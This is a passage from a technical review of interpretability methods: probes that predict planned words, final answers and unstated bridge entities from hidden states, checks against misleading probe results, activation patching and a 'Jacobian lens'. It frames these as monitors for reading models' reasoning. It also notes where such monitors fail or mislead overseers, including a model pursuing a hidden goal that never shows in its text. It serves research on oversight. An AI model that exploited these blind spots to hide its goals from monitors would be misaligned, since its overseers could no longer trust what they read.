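Researchers read ahead in this way before they had causal tests for planning. In 2023, Pal and colleagues trained a probe that could predict a model's output several tokens ahead from a single hidden state, though only in some layers, according to Nainani and colleagues. Pochinkov and colleagues later found that the line break between two paragraphs carries information about the topic of the next one.

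*ParaScopes* (2025) describes a distinction that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024 to explain such results. In *pre-caching*, a model computes something now because it will be useful later. With *breadcrumbs*, what the model computes for the next token also happens to be useful later. A probe can succeed in either case, but only pre-caching resembles planning.

How far ahead a probe can read depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that generated strings from an artificial grammar held information mostly about the next few tokens. When models had to find a path through a network of points, their internal state before writing contained more information about the second stop than the first. Xu and colleagues, who found a short horizon in written reasoning, had the right token among their top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens.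 The work reviewed in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) had not settled how far ahead researchers can read the events of an open-ended story.

Other probes predict properties of the response as a whole. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small nonlinear probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt, mostly in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They predicted how long the response would be, how many reasoning steps it would contain, which animal would appear in a story and which option the model would choose after explaining itself. They also predicted whether an answer would be correct and whether the model's verdict on a factual statement would match the truth. (Similar probes can predict whether a response will be unsafe.)

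The probes beat random guessing on every property, and they still worked on a second set of prompts for the same task. They also predicted length much better than the models did when asked to estimate it. When Dong and colleagues applied probes for the animal and for correctness at points throughout the response, accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again near the end.

They call this "response planning", but they leave open whether the models use the information. As with answer probes, the prompt's text alone may be enough to predict some of these properties, since a question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem will usually get a longer answer than a request for a capital city. This matters to someone who wants to know whether the model has decided anything, but not to an operator who only wants to estimate computing costs.

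Hanna and Ameisen tested this with the story task, in which models continued the opening sentence of a children's story with a sentence introducing an animal. Probes on Llama 3 8B predicted which of the four most common animals would appear, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. (F1 combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of actual cases it detects, and a perfect score is 1.) Hanna and Ameisen then replaced every layer's hidden state at the end of the prompt with one from a prompt that had led to a different animal.

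If the model had planned the animal there, the new story should have contained the other prompt's animal. This happened less than 10% of the time in every model tested, and in most cases the animal didn't change. The models could still read the rest of the original prompt, so the experiment doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere or spread over several tokens. But the result is strong evidence that the signal the probe found wasn't enough to determine the animal.

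The stories give little sign of backward planning. One includes "a small, curious fox", but many animals are small and curious, so the model could have written those words before choosing a fox.

### From the planned word to the plan

Newer tools describe a hidden state in sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method that trains one copy of a model to describe a hidden state in English and another to reconstruct it from the description. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet, the description showed that the model was planning to end on "rabbit".

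The researchers also changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, converted both versions back into hidden states and steered the model along the difference. The model then ended its line with "mouse" about half the time, according to Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. (Researchers have made a similar swap, from "fight" to "light", with the Jacobian lens.)

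Šekrst and Geld argue that these descriptions can still mislead. Training rewards a description if the second copy can reconstruct the hidden state from it, and a description can contain enough information for that while being wrong about what the state does. The "mouse" experiment partly answers this objection by showing that the part of the description naming the rhyme is connected to what the model writes. It doesn't check anything else the description might contain, such as why the model favoured "rabbit" or how it would reach that word. "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the intervention gave the model a new target word without the reason that had led it to "rabbit".

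Rhymes are also unusually easy to study, because researchers know roughly where the planned word will appear and can recognise it when it does. A model working towards a hidden goal might never write a word that gives the goal away. For such cases, Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a broader action, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion, and tracing which internal features led to it. They note that few researchers have tried this, and that tracing features in large models is still a major technical challenge even for ordinary text.

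## Checking that a probe reads a decision and not the next words

A hidden state that reveals an upcoming word is useful for studying rhymes, but it can cause false alarms when the aim is to read a model's final answer. A model often discusses several candidates in its chain of thought before settling on one. Suppose it is working out which of three pupils broke a window and is about to write "Brown was at home that day". Just before "Brown", its hidden state must carry that name, because the next token depends on it. An answer probe may pick up the name and indicate that the model has chosen Brown, when the model is about to rule him out.

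Han and colleagues argue that a probe trained only on the final answer can't separate a decision from the words the model is about to write, a criticism aimed partly at studies that found answers early in the reasoning. They tracked a probe's accuracy around the point where Qwen3.5-4B first wrote its answer in its conclusion. Sixteen tokens before that point, the probe identified the final answer 18% of the time, which is about chance. Its accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. If the probe had been reading a settled decision, it would probably have stayed accurate after the model wrote the answer.

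### Two targets at one position

The test trains two probes of the same kind at the same token, one to predict the candidate the model will name next and the other to predict the model's final answer. It uses a synthetic task called DecisionDepth, in which the model follows a chain of rules or code names to pick one candidate. Each candidate appears once in the problem, in the same role and at a random place, so the wording doesn't give the answer away.

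They read the hidden state at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. They kept only solutions that ended with the right candidate but had not yet named it at that point. The next candidate mentioned therefore always differed from the final answer, so a probe that was reading upcoming text would predict the next mention well and the final answer badly.

The probe compares the hidden state x with a vector a_k for each candidate k:

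s_k = (Ux) · (V a_k)

Training adjusts the matrices U and V, which compress each vector to four numbers, so the probe can memorise little. The probe predicts the candidate with the highest score.

With K candidates, chance is 1/K for the final answer but 1/(K − 1) for the next mention, which is never the right candidate. Averaged over the problems, these levels were 0.186 and 0.234. Han and colleagues subtract them before comparing the two targets, and call the result the *emission gap*:

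gap = (next-mention accuracy − its chance level) − (final-answer accuracy − its chance level)

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

The probe almost always predicted which candidate the model was about to name, but it could barely predict which one the model would choose. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 0.575. The main readings came from Qwen's last layer, where a signal for the next token is expected, but the pattern was the same at three earlier layers. At those layers, the next-mention probe scored between 91% and 97%, while the final-answer probe was never clearly above chance.

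These results cover only solutions in which the model named a wrong candidate first. When Han and colleagues included positions after the model had named its answer, the final answer became slightly readable in Qwen3.5-4B (23%, compared with 19% by chance).

### The opposite result on MMLU

The same paper contains a counterexample. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and let it reason at length. This time they used attention probes that read all the reasoning so far, one to predict the model's final answer and one to predict the next option it would mention. They tested the probes at every point where the two differed. Each probe beat its baseline of always guessing the most common letter, the final-answer probe by 63 percentage points and the next-mention probe by only 23.

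The final-answer probe seems to have been reading the model's own choice. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12%. It also beat the baseline by 40 points before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter. The comparison between 63 and 23 is somewhat unfair, though, because the final answer stays the same throughout a solution while the next mention keeps changing. Even always guessing the best single letter for each question would get only 58% of next mentions right.

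To find out why the order had reversed, they tried to run Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-8B on both tasks with the same reader. The DecisionDepth runs failed because some of the next-mention probes didn't learn. For Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of 12 reduced their error on the training data. For Qwen3-8B, one probe at each layer ended training with a higher error than it started with. Under rules fixed beforehand, neither model's DecisionDepth results were valid.

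In an exploratory result on MMLU, the final answer was ahead by 36 points at one layer of Qwen3.5-4B. The same model showed both patterns, so a difference between models can't be the whole explanation. But the task, the positions, the reader and the prompt all changed together, and any of them could be responsible.

Han and colleagues conclude that a strong answer readout doesn't by itself show that a model has decided, or when it did. They recommend also testing for the next mention at the same positions and reporting both results. They don't claim that models lack information about their final answer before writing it, that upcoming text explains the early answers other researchers found, or that naming a candidate influences the choice.

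The risk is probably greatest for probes that read single tokens in the middle of a discussion. It is lower for a probe at the end of the prompt, such as the one Cox and colleagues used, because the model usually doesn't start its reasoning with a candidate.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to upcoming text. Retraining it on shuffled labels shows whether it can succeed without any real connection between hidden states and answers. When Han and colleagues ran this check on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the next-mention probe scored 43% with shuffled labels when it should have scored about 33%. The model tended to discuss the options in order, which made some letters more common at the chosen positions. They did not count that experiment as support, although the gap was still large (0.33) when they used the shuffled score as the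 chance level.

Shuffling won't expose a probe that recognises particular words and remembers what label goes with them. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They were probing an older language model, ELMo, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. In their *control task*, each distinct word gets a random part of speech and keeps it in every sentence. The hidden states can't contain a grammatical pattern that matches these labels, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. The difference between the two scores is the probe's *selectivity*:

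| Probe | Real labels | Random labels per word | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network probe could have got most of its score by memorising. To adapt this test to Anachronisms, a researcher could give each historical figure a random "yes" or "no" label. A probe that learned these labels well might also be recognising names on the real task.

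Low selectivity is a reason to suspect that a probe has learned the task itself, but it isn't proof. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe that scored 74% on random labels, though other evidence in the paper suggested that this probe did little learning of its own. The paper questions the assumption that a model's representations can't help a probe predict random labels.

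### Planted signals and larger readers

Those two checks are for high scores, but a low score also needs checking, because the probe may be too weak to find a signal that is there. Han and colleagues tested this on DecisionDepth by adding a vector for the correct candidate to each hidden state and retraining the final-answer probe. Accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B rose from 22.1% without the vector to 97.5% with it. It was 31.7% with a tenth of the vector and 24.9% with about a thirtieth. A real answer signal, if it resembled the planted one, must therefore have been very faint. The probe could still have missed a signal in some other form.

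Testing a probe on planted signals before using it on real hidden states makes a negative result more credible. Another experiment tested whether a probe could read the final answer at the end of MMLU prompts. The researchers first planted signals based on the text of the options, but the probe couldn't find these reliably, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative. They then planted a code for the option's position in the list, and the probe found it 88% of the time at a tenth of the full strength. Only then did they look at the real hidden states, where the probe scored 26.6% against a chance level of 25%. The failure to detect an answer is therefore credible for this probe, at this layer, under this prompt.

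Han and colleagues tested whether a larger reader finds something that a small one misses. They trained four readers on hidden states from before the reasoning, the largest with 6.3 million parameters. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy on the training data rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new problems stayed between 16% and 19%, around chance, so the larger readers only memorised more. The test didn't cover the positions just before a mention, so a larger reader might still have found the final answer there.

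Larger probes can also show gains when the signals they read add no information. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested whether signals about how an image passed through a classifier could help predict errors better than the classifier's stated confidence alone. To check their method, they generated artificial labels from the confidence alone, so the extra signals could not help. A small neural network probe still showed a gain in 308 of 600 comparisons, while a linear probe showed none.

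The cause was a software option that kept the most accurate version of each probe, although the researchers were comparing the quality of the probes' probabilities. This stopped the baseline probe too early and made the other one look better. Choosing versions by the quality of their probabilities removed the false gains, but the corrected comparison missed a weak planted signal in all 20 attempts in each of two settings. Planted signals are still necessary after a repair because a test that gives no false alarms may also be unable to detect anything.

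### New kinds of question and cheaper predictors

Ordinary test questions usually resemble the training questions, so they may not reveal what a probe has learned. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." By layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this kind. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes between layers 4 and 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning that they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time.

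The probe had apparently learned something like whether the city and the country belong together, which matches the truth only when the statement doesn't contain "not". Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well. A developer who tested only statements without negation would have had no reason to prefer those layers.

Some other changes affect probes less. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) finds that changes in register leave the truth signal largely intact, though it reports failures on negated statements and on a different collection of medical questions. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), a probe trained on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly outperformed the baseline methods on other datasets, except on grade-school mathematics. A monitor's builders should therefore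 test it on the kinds of question it will be used for, because success on one new dataset may not carry over to another.

How researchers divide their data matters for the same reason. Hidden states from the same solution resemble each other, so they should all go into either the training set or the test set. Picking the layer that does best on the test questions can also inflate the probe's score, so Mendi and Bent chose layers using only the training data.

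Even a probe that passes on new questions may add little to what a simpler method provides. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models they tested. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as the number of sentences and signs of backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The probe's advantage was real but smaller than the 0.05 they had required in advance.

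They also tried to find the step after which a wrong solution could no longer recover, but no single probe did this better than a rule based only on the solution's length. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe for spotting physics questions where a model was prone to a misleading shortcut scored only 0.033 higher than a classifier based on the model's uncertainty, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither comparison shows that the probes were reading nothing, but an operator who needs only a warning of likely errors may not need access to hidden states.

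### When a probe fails to learn

A low score is not evidence about the model if the probe never learned its task. When Han and colleagues applied their MMLU method to DecisionDepth, the next-mention probes for Qwen3-8B finished training with errors close to what uniform guessing would give, so they had not learned theirs. Their accuracy therefore can't show whether the hidden states contained the next mention. A simpler probe had read it 97% of the time in Qwen3.5-4B on the same task, although at different positions and with a different prompt.

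A probe's error on its training data should be well below that of guessing before anyone interprets its score on new data. If it isn't, the labels, the learning rate or the probe's design may be at fault, and the test is inconclusive rather than negative.

### Changing the signal

None of these checks shows whether the model uses the signal. Patching can test that, but it needs controls of its own.

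*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the result can depend on the direction of the patch. Copying a hidden state from a run that gives the right answer into a run that gives a wrong one tests whether that state is enough to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether the right answer depends on the original state. If either of two components can supply the answer, breaking one of them changes nothing, even though the model may have been using it. Sometimes one component also partly takes over when another is damaged.

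The choice of comparison prompt determines what a patch can reveal. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" locates information about the landmark, while patching between English and Italian versions of the first prompt locates information about the language. The size of the effect can also depend on how researchers measure it and alter the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) offers tentative evidence that some alterations put a model in states it would not normally enter.

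Han and colleagues first tried steering along the direction their probe responded to. As a check, they steered at the point where the model writes its answer. Steering changed none of 400 answers even there, so they drew no conclusion from this method.

They then exchanged whole hidden states within one solution. They took the state just before the model named some candidate B and replaced it with the state from just before it named another candidate, C:

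| Replacement for the state before "B" | Model names C next | Model still names B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| State before a mention of C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| State from a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| State before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Noise of the same size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

In the controls, noise had almost no effect, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the change. Using a state from elsewhere in the text doesn't explain it either, because a state from before another mention of B left B in place. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of solutions after the exchange with C, compared with 0.3% without any exchange.

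This fits the view that the state before a mention controls what the model says next without determining what it decides. Han and colleagues call the experiment exploratory because they designed it after the steering failed and did not set in advance how small an effect on the answer would count as none. They also note that the full state just before a word must contain whatever the model needs to write it, so success there was close to guaranteed. The stability of the answer is more informative, but the model could still read the original problem and its earlier steps and may have worked out the answer from them.

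### Moving reasoning into a direct answer

Patching can also test whether a hidden state from written reasoning is enough to produce the right answer in a prompt without that reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of grade-school word problems when it wrote out its reasoning and 8.7% when told to give only the answer. They then replaced the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt with the hidden state at one token of the written reasoning for the same problem.

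For 99.5% of problems, at least one such patch led to the right answer, but they tried thousands of patches for a typical problem. When they replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% still led to the right answer. The content of the states evidently mattered, but with so many attempts, some would have succeeded without it.

The patched states often restarted the model's reasoning instead of supplying an answer. When the model wrote out full reasoning after a patch, it was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only an answer. States from the first quarter of the reasoning worked more often than those from the last quarter, which would be odd if the states mainly carried the finished answer.

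Mehrafarin and Konstas extended this to 25 tasks and two models in a November 2026 follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They labelled each reasoning state "recovering" if patching it in gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't, then trained linear probes to tell the two apart. On new questions, the probes' average AUROC was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

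States from early in the reasoning recover more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a token's position. An adapted control task tests for this by shuffling the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. Probes trained on these labels averaged only 0.55 and 0.53. The real probes also did better than chance on nearly all the other tasks, though by a much smaller margin.

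They next tried to use the difference. For each question, they averaged the recovering states to get c⁺ and the failed states to get c⁻, and computed a direction

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

Before the model wrote anything, they turned the last hidden state of the direct-answer prompt to point along d, without changing its length. Average accuracy over the 25 tasks was as follows:

| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
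|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Turned towards the question's own d | 85% | 86% |
| Turned towards its failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Turned towards the task's average d | 46% | 50% |

Given a separate direction for each question, a model wrote about 19 tokens, a tenth of what it wrote when reasoning. But nobody could use this method to answer new questions, because the labels depend on knowing the right answer.

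The labels also make the gain hard to interpret. On a question whose answer is "yes", any state that pushes the model towards "yes" counts as recovering, so the average of many such states may only represent "yes". Llama's results on true-or-false logic expressions seem to fit this explanation. It got 100% right in about three tokens, but only 7% when steered towards the failed states. Guessing would get about half right. Arithmetic is better evidence because a random push is unlikely to produce the right number. On multi-step sums, Llama went from under 1% to 82% and wrote out short calculations before answering.

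The average direction for a task didn't help, even on the questions Mehrafarin and Konstas had used to build it. So recovering states share something a probe can read across questions, but pushing the model along a shared direction doesn't produce right answers.

These patches also show only what a state can do in a different run. On questions that a model got wrong both with and without reasoning, its own direction led to the right answer in 64% of cases for Llama and 70% for Qwen. The original reasoning contained states that could lead to the right answer, but the model still wrote a wrong one. A monitor that used such a state to predict the model's conclusion would have been wrong.

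### A checklist for answer probes

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Train the same probe on the next candidate mentioned | The next mention is much easier to read than the final answer |
| Shuffle the labels | The score stays above chance |
| Give each distinct name or topic a random label | The probe learns these labels almost as well as the real ones |
| Plant a weak answer signal | The probe misses it |
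| Try a larger reader after a low score | Accuracy on new questions rises, so the smaller reader was missing something |
| Test negated statements and new kinds of question | AUROC falls to 0.5 or below |
| Predict the answer from text, length or stated confidence | The cheaper method does as well |
| Look at the error on the training data | It stays near the level of guessing |
| Patch in the signal from another run | The answer doesn't change as expected, or noise changes it just as often |

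## Finding the unstated middle facts in multi-step questions

Even an answer probe that passes every check reveals only the model's conclusion. Researchers test whether a readout can also recover the steps by asking the model questions whose unstated middle step they already know.

A model can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", although "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. If the model worked this out, it had to identify the animal as a spider and then recall how many legs spiders have. Researchers call the spider the *bridge entity*, because it connects the two facts, and they call each lookup a *hop*.

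Finding the unstated middle fact is about the easiest test of a process readout, because one step is missing, it is usually a single name, and the researcher knows what it should be.

### Looking for Stevie Wonder

An early large test came from Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded how strongly it pointed to the first token of his name:

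recall_ℓ = log softmax(LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W), read at the token "Stevie"

One such score means little, because a famous name may score well in any prompt. The researchers therefore compared it with the score from a prompt that didn't describe Stevie Wonder, such as one with "Thriller" in place of "Superstition". In three sizes of Llama 2, the prompt with the right description produced the higher score about 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

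To test the second hop, the researchers changed the hidden state to increase this score and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer 60% of the time. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance. This rate varied a lot by type of question, and for some types it was more than 80%. Larger models did better on the first hop but hardly any better on the second.

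Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each hop takes place. They used Patchscopes, a method in which the model describes one of its own hidden states. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they took the hidden state at "Imagine" and substituted it for a placeholder at the end of a second prompt, after a list of names with short descriptions, such as Syria and Leonardo DiCaprio. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the state as containing the bridge entity.

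On questions that six open models answered correctly, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at this position 46% to 75% of the time. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average, and the answer, Yoko Ono in this case, first appeared at the end of the question at layer 13.5. The model seems to find John Lennon first and then look up his wife.

Patchscopes also found the correct answer for 33% to 65% of the questions the models got wrong. Anyone using it to predict the models' answers would have missed those mistakes.

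### Right answers without a middle step

When a reader doesn't find the bridge entity, the model may not have used it. Suppose a question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model trained on text where her name often appears near "United States" could give the right answer without working out that she was born in 1984. Researchers call this a *shortcut*. Even a perfect process readout of that run would not contain 1984.

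Biran and colleagues tried to remove questions that a model could answer through shortcuts. They deleted parts of each question, and if a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they discarded the question for that model.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) used a stricter control in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They searched about 4.8 billion documents, as a stand-in for the models' unpublished training data, and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They also removed questions where a model could guess the answer from the wording. By their analysis, 85% of the questions in one earlier dataset allowed shortcuts.

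They tested 41 models on the remaining questions, counting only cases where a model knew both facts separately and didn't write down the bridge entity connecting them. The best models combined the facts about 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only about 5% of the time when it was a year. When the models wrote out their reasoning, they did much better and the gap between question types was much smaller.

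The figure for countries comes from only 166 of the dataset's 7,232 questions. Another 6,975 have a year as the bridge entity, so an average over the whole dataset would mostly measure how well models handle years. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. But the contrast between countries and years is large enough to matter, and the bridge entity was readable more often in the kinds of question that models answered well. An overseer can't assume that a readout that finds countries will also find years, or that the model represents the year at all.

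### When the answer appears first

If models always resolved the steps of a question in order, an overseer could sort the readouts by layer and recover the chain of reasoning. Some models do resolve them in order. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on invented facts, such as who Jennifer's instructor is, and on questions that chained up to four of these facts. With enough training, the models answered new four-step questions perfectly, though on the larger dataset this took 100 times as many training questions as two-step questions did.

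Yao and colleagues used linear probes to recover the answer to a four-step question and all three bridge entities, the unstated intermediate answers, from the last token. They then patched in hidden states from questions that differed in only one of these entities. Changing the first entity mattered most at layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly at layers 2 and 3, and later entities mattered at deeper layers. These models therefore used the steps that the probes could read, in the expected order.

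They also proved that, in the worst case, a model needs more layers as the number of steps k grows:

L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here L is the number of layers, p is the precision of the model's numbers in bits, d is the length of its hidden states and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the model's attention doesn't depend on whom the question is about. The result is about growth and doesn't show that a four-step question needs four layers. For a model with 16-bit numbers, hidden states of length 768 and 12 heads, the denominator is about 1.2 million.

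Ordinary pretrained models are less tidy. In *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. They used only questions where the model got the full question and every single fact right. For Llama 3 on four-step questions, these were the average layers at which each fact first became readable:

| Fact | At the end of the subject's name | At the end of the question |
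|---|---|---|
| First bridge entity | 5.61 | 19.43 |
| Second bridge entity | 5.59 | 13.18 |
| Third bridge entity | 4.06 | 6.08 |
| Answer | 4.64 | 4.24 |

At the end of the question, the order is exactly backwards. The answer became readable there at layer 4.24, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject's name, at layer 5.61. These are different positions in the text, but the comparison still matters because a hidden state can use earlier positions only through what lower layers computed there. If the answer was really present at layer 4, the model can't have derived it from a bridge entity that first formed at layer 5 or 6.

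Liu and colleagues call this *layer-order inversion*. They found none in two-step questions, which most earlier studies had used, but found more of it as the number of steps grew. Their explanation is that early layers recall many facts associated with the words so far, including likely answers, and that attention in later layers picks out the relevant one. The early answer would then be closer to a guess based on association than to the result of working through the steps.

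Their intervention results fit this account. In GPT-J, corrupting the early layers at the last few tokens reduced the probability of the right answer more than corrupting them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of steps. In Llama 3, the stronger model, corrupting the early layers had much less effect at the last few tokens than at the subject. Llama 3's early answer was readable, but it seems to have contributed little to the final answer.

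Part of the inversion may come from Patchscopes, the method used to read the hidden states. Its descriptions of early layers are noisy, though the result for Llama 3 held when Liu and colleagues filtered out doubtful ones. It also runs the hidden state through further layers of the model, which might complete a lookup that the original run had not yet made. A model could also know every individual fact and still use a shortcut from the subject to the answer.

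An overseer who sorts readouts by layer may reconstruct the model's reasoning incorrectly. Suppose that in a model that assesses loan applications, "refuse" becomes readable at layer 4, "high risk" at layer 6 and "debts" at layer 19. The model may have decided to refuse and found its reasons afterwards, or it may have started with a hunch and then properly reached the same answer from the debts. Even if the order were reversed, the overseer would need to check that changing the signal for "debts" changes the answer before concluding that the debts caused the refusal.

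### Finding the middle fact and failing to use it

A model can also find the right bridge entity and still get the answer wrong. Biran and colleagues collected questions that models got wrong even though they could recall both facts separately. Using Patchscopes, they found the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of these questions, but in Llama 3 8B it appeared at layer 11.9, three layers later than in the questions the model got right. They suspected that by then too few layers remained, or that the remaining layers didn't store the second fact.

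They tested this by *back-patching*, which means copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and letting the model continue, so that the state passes through the layers in between a second time. For 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position, at least one such patch produced the right answer. This is a generous measure, since a 32-layer model offers nearly 500 pairs of layers to try. More processing could often have corrected the answer, but nobody would know in advance which pair to use.

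Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced a failure of this kind in small models that they trained from scratch (*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, August 2026). The models learned 40,000 single facts. About 95% of these facts could also appear in two-step training questions, while the rest appeared only on their own. After training, the models could answer new two-step questions if they had practised combining the second fact with others, but stayed near chance if they had not, even though they knew the fact.

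By layer 5 of 8, the models represented the bridge entity well, so it wasn't the problem. The representation also became much more consistent as training went on. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the entity's hidden state with one for the same entity from a different fact, the trained models usually still gave the right answer.

The failure came in the upper layers. When a model recalls a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into the right output token. A simple linear formula predicted the upper layers' output almost perfectly. The upper layers therefore never learned to start from a bridge entity and look up a fact about it that they had not practised.

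Zhang and colleagues largely fixed this by making the model run the same four layers twice, so the layers that had learned to look up facts could also process the bridge entity. Accuracy rose to 97% when the model had practised only the first fact and to 84% when it had practised neither. On questions built from real-world facts, the same design reached 79% and 66% in these two cases.

These are small models with unusually controlled training, so larger models may fail for other reasons as well. Still, the experiment suggests a risk in relying on monitors that reveal only part of a model's reasoning. A monitor that found "spider" in such a model would be right about the first step, and an overseer might take this as a sign of sound reasoning even though the model could be about to give the wrong number of legs.

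### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens and Patchscopes both have trouble with middle steps. The logit lens becomes unreliable in earlier layers, and Patchscopes requires the model to do further computation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the *Jacobian lens*, a method for estimating which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

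A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much each number in the last layer's hidden state would change if someone slightly altered each number in an earlier one. The researchers computed these tables for a layer ℓ on 1,000 texts and averaged them:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers all the texts, every position t where the alteration could occur, and every position t′ from there onwards where it could have an effect. To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this average table and apply the model's usual output layer:

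lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(LayerNorm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) W)

The result is a ranked list of tokens. If J_ℓ is replaced with a matrix that changes nothing, the formula becomes the logit lens.

Averaging a signal's effects across texts separates a concept from the use a model makes of it in a particular text. Suppose that strengthening a signal raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of three texts. It also raises the score of "8" by 3 in a text about counting legs, but has no effect on "8" in the other two. "8" would rank first in the text about legs, but on average "spider" gains 2 and "8" gains 1, so the lens labels the signal "spider".

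The tuned lens, which learns to match the model's final output, often skips the middle step and shows the answer instead.

The Jacobian lens works best in the middle layers of the network. If the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are numbered from 0 to 100, the lens's readings are mostly meaningless until about layer 38. From about layer 92 onward, they switch to showing the next token the model will write.

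### Replacing the spider with an ant

For the question about the web-spinning animal, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. To test whether the model used it, the researchers exchanged the signals for "spider" and "ant". Let v_s and v_a be the lens's directions for the two words, and let c_s and c_a be the amounts of each in the hidden state. The exchange is

h′ = h + (c_a − c_s)v_s + (c_s − c_a)v_a

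If the hidden state contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", the exchange removes 4 units of "spider" and adds 4 of "ant", leaving everything else in the state the same. After the exchange, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6".

They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high for an edit to one concept, but three in ten edits still failed on Sonnet and Opus.

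The "spider" direction might contain a little of the answer, so that replacing it with "ant" works by adding some "6". To test this, the researchers swapped the answers directly and compared the layers where each edit worked. The "spider" edit took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth. If it had worked only by adding the answer, the two edits should have taken effect at the same depth.

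Another objection is that a different readout might have found the middle fact just as well. To check, the researchers built a probe for each bridge entity without using the lens, then split it into a combination of up to 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part made up only about 10% to 15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and this fell to 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the lens directions in later layers. An ordinary probe for "spider" may therefore respond mostly to parts of the hidden state that the model hardly uses for this question.

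The model could also use one signal to answer several questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the capital, language and continent to match. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded at double strength.

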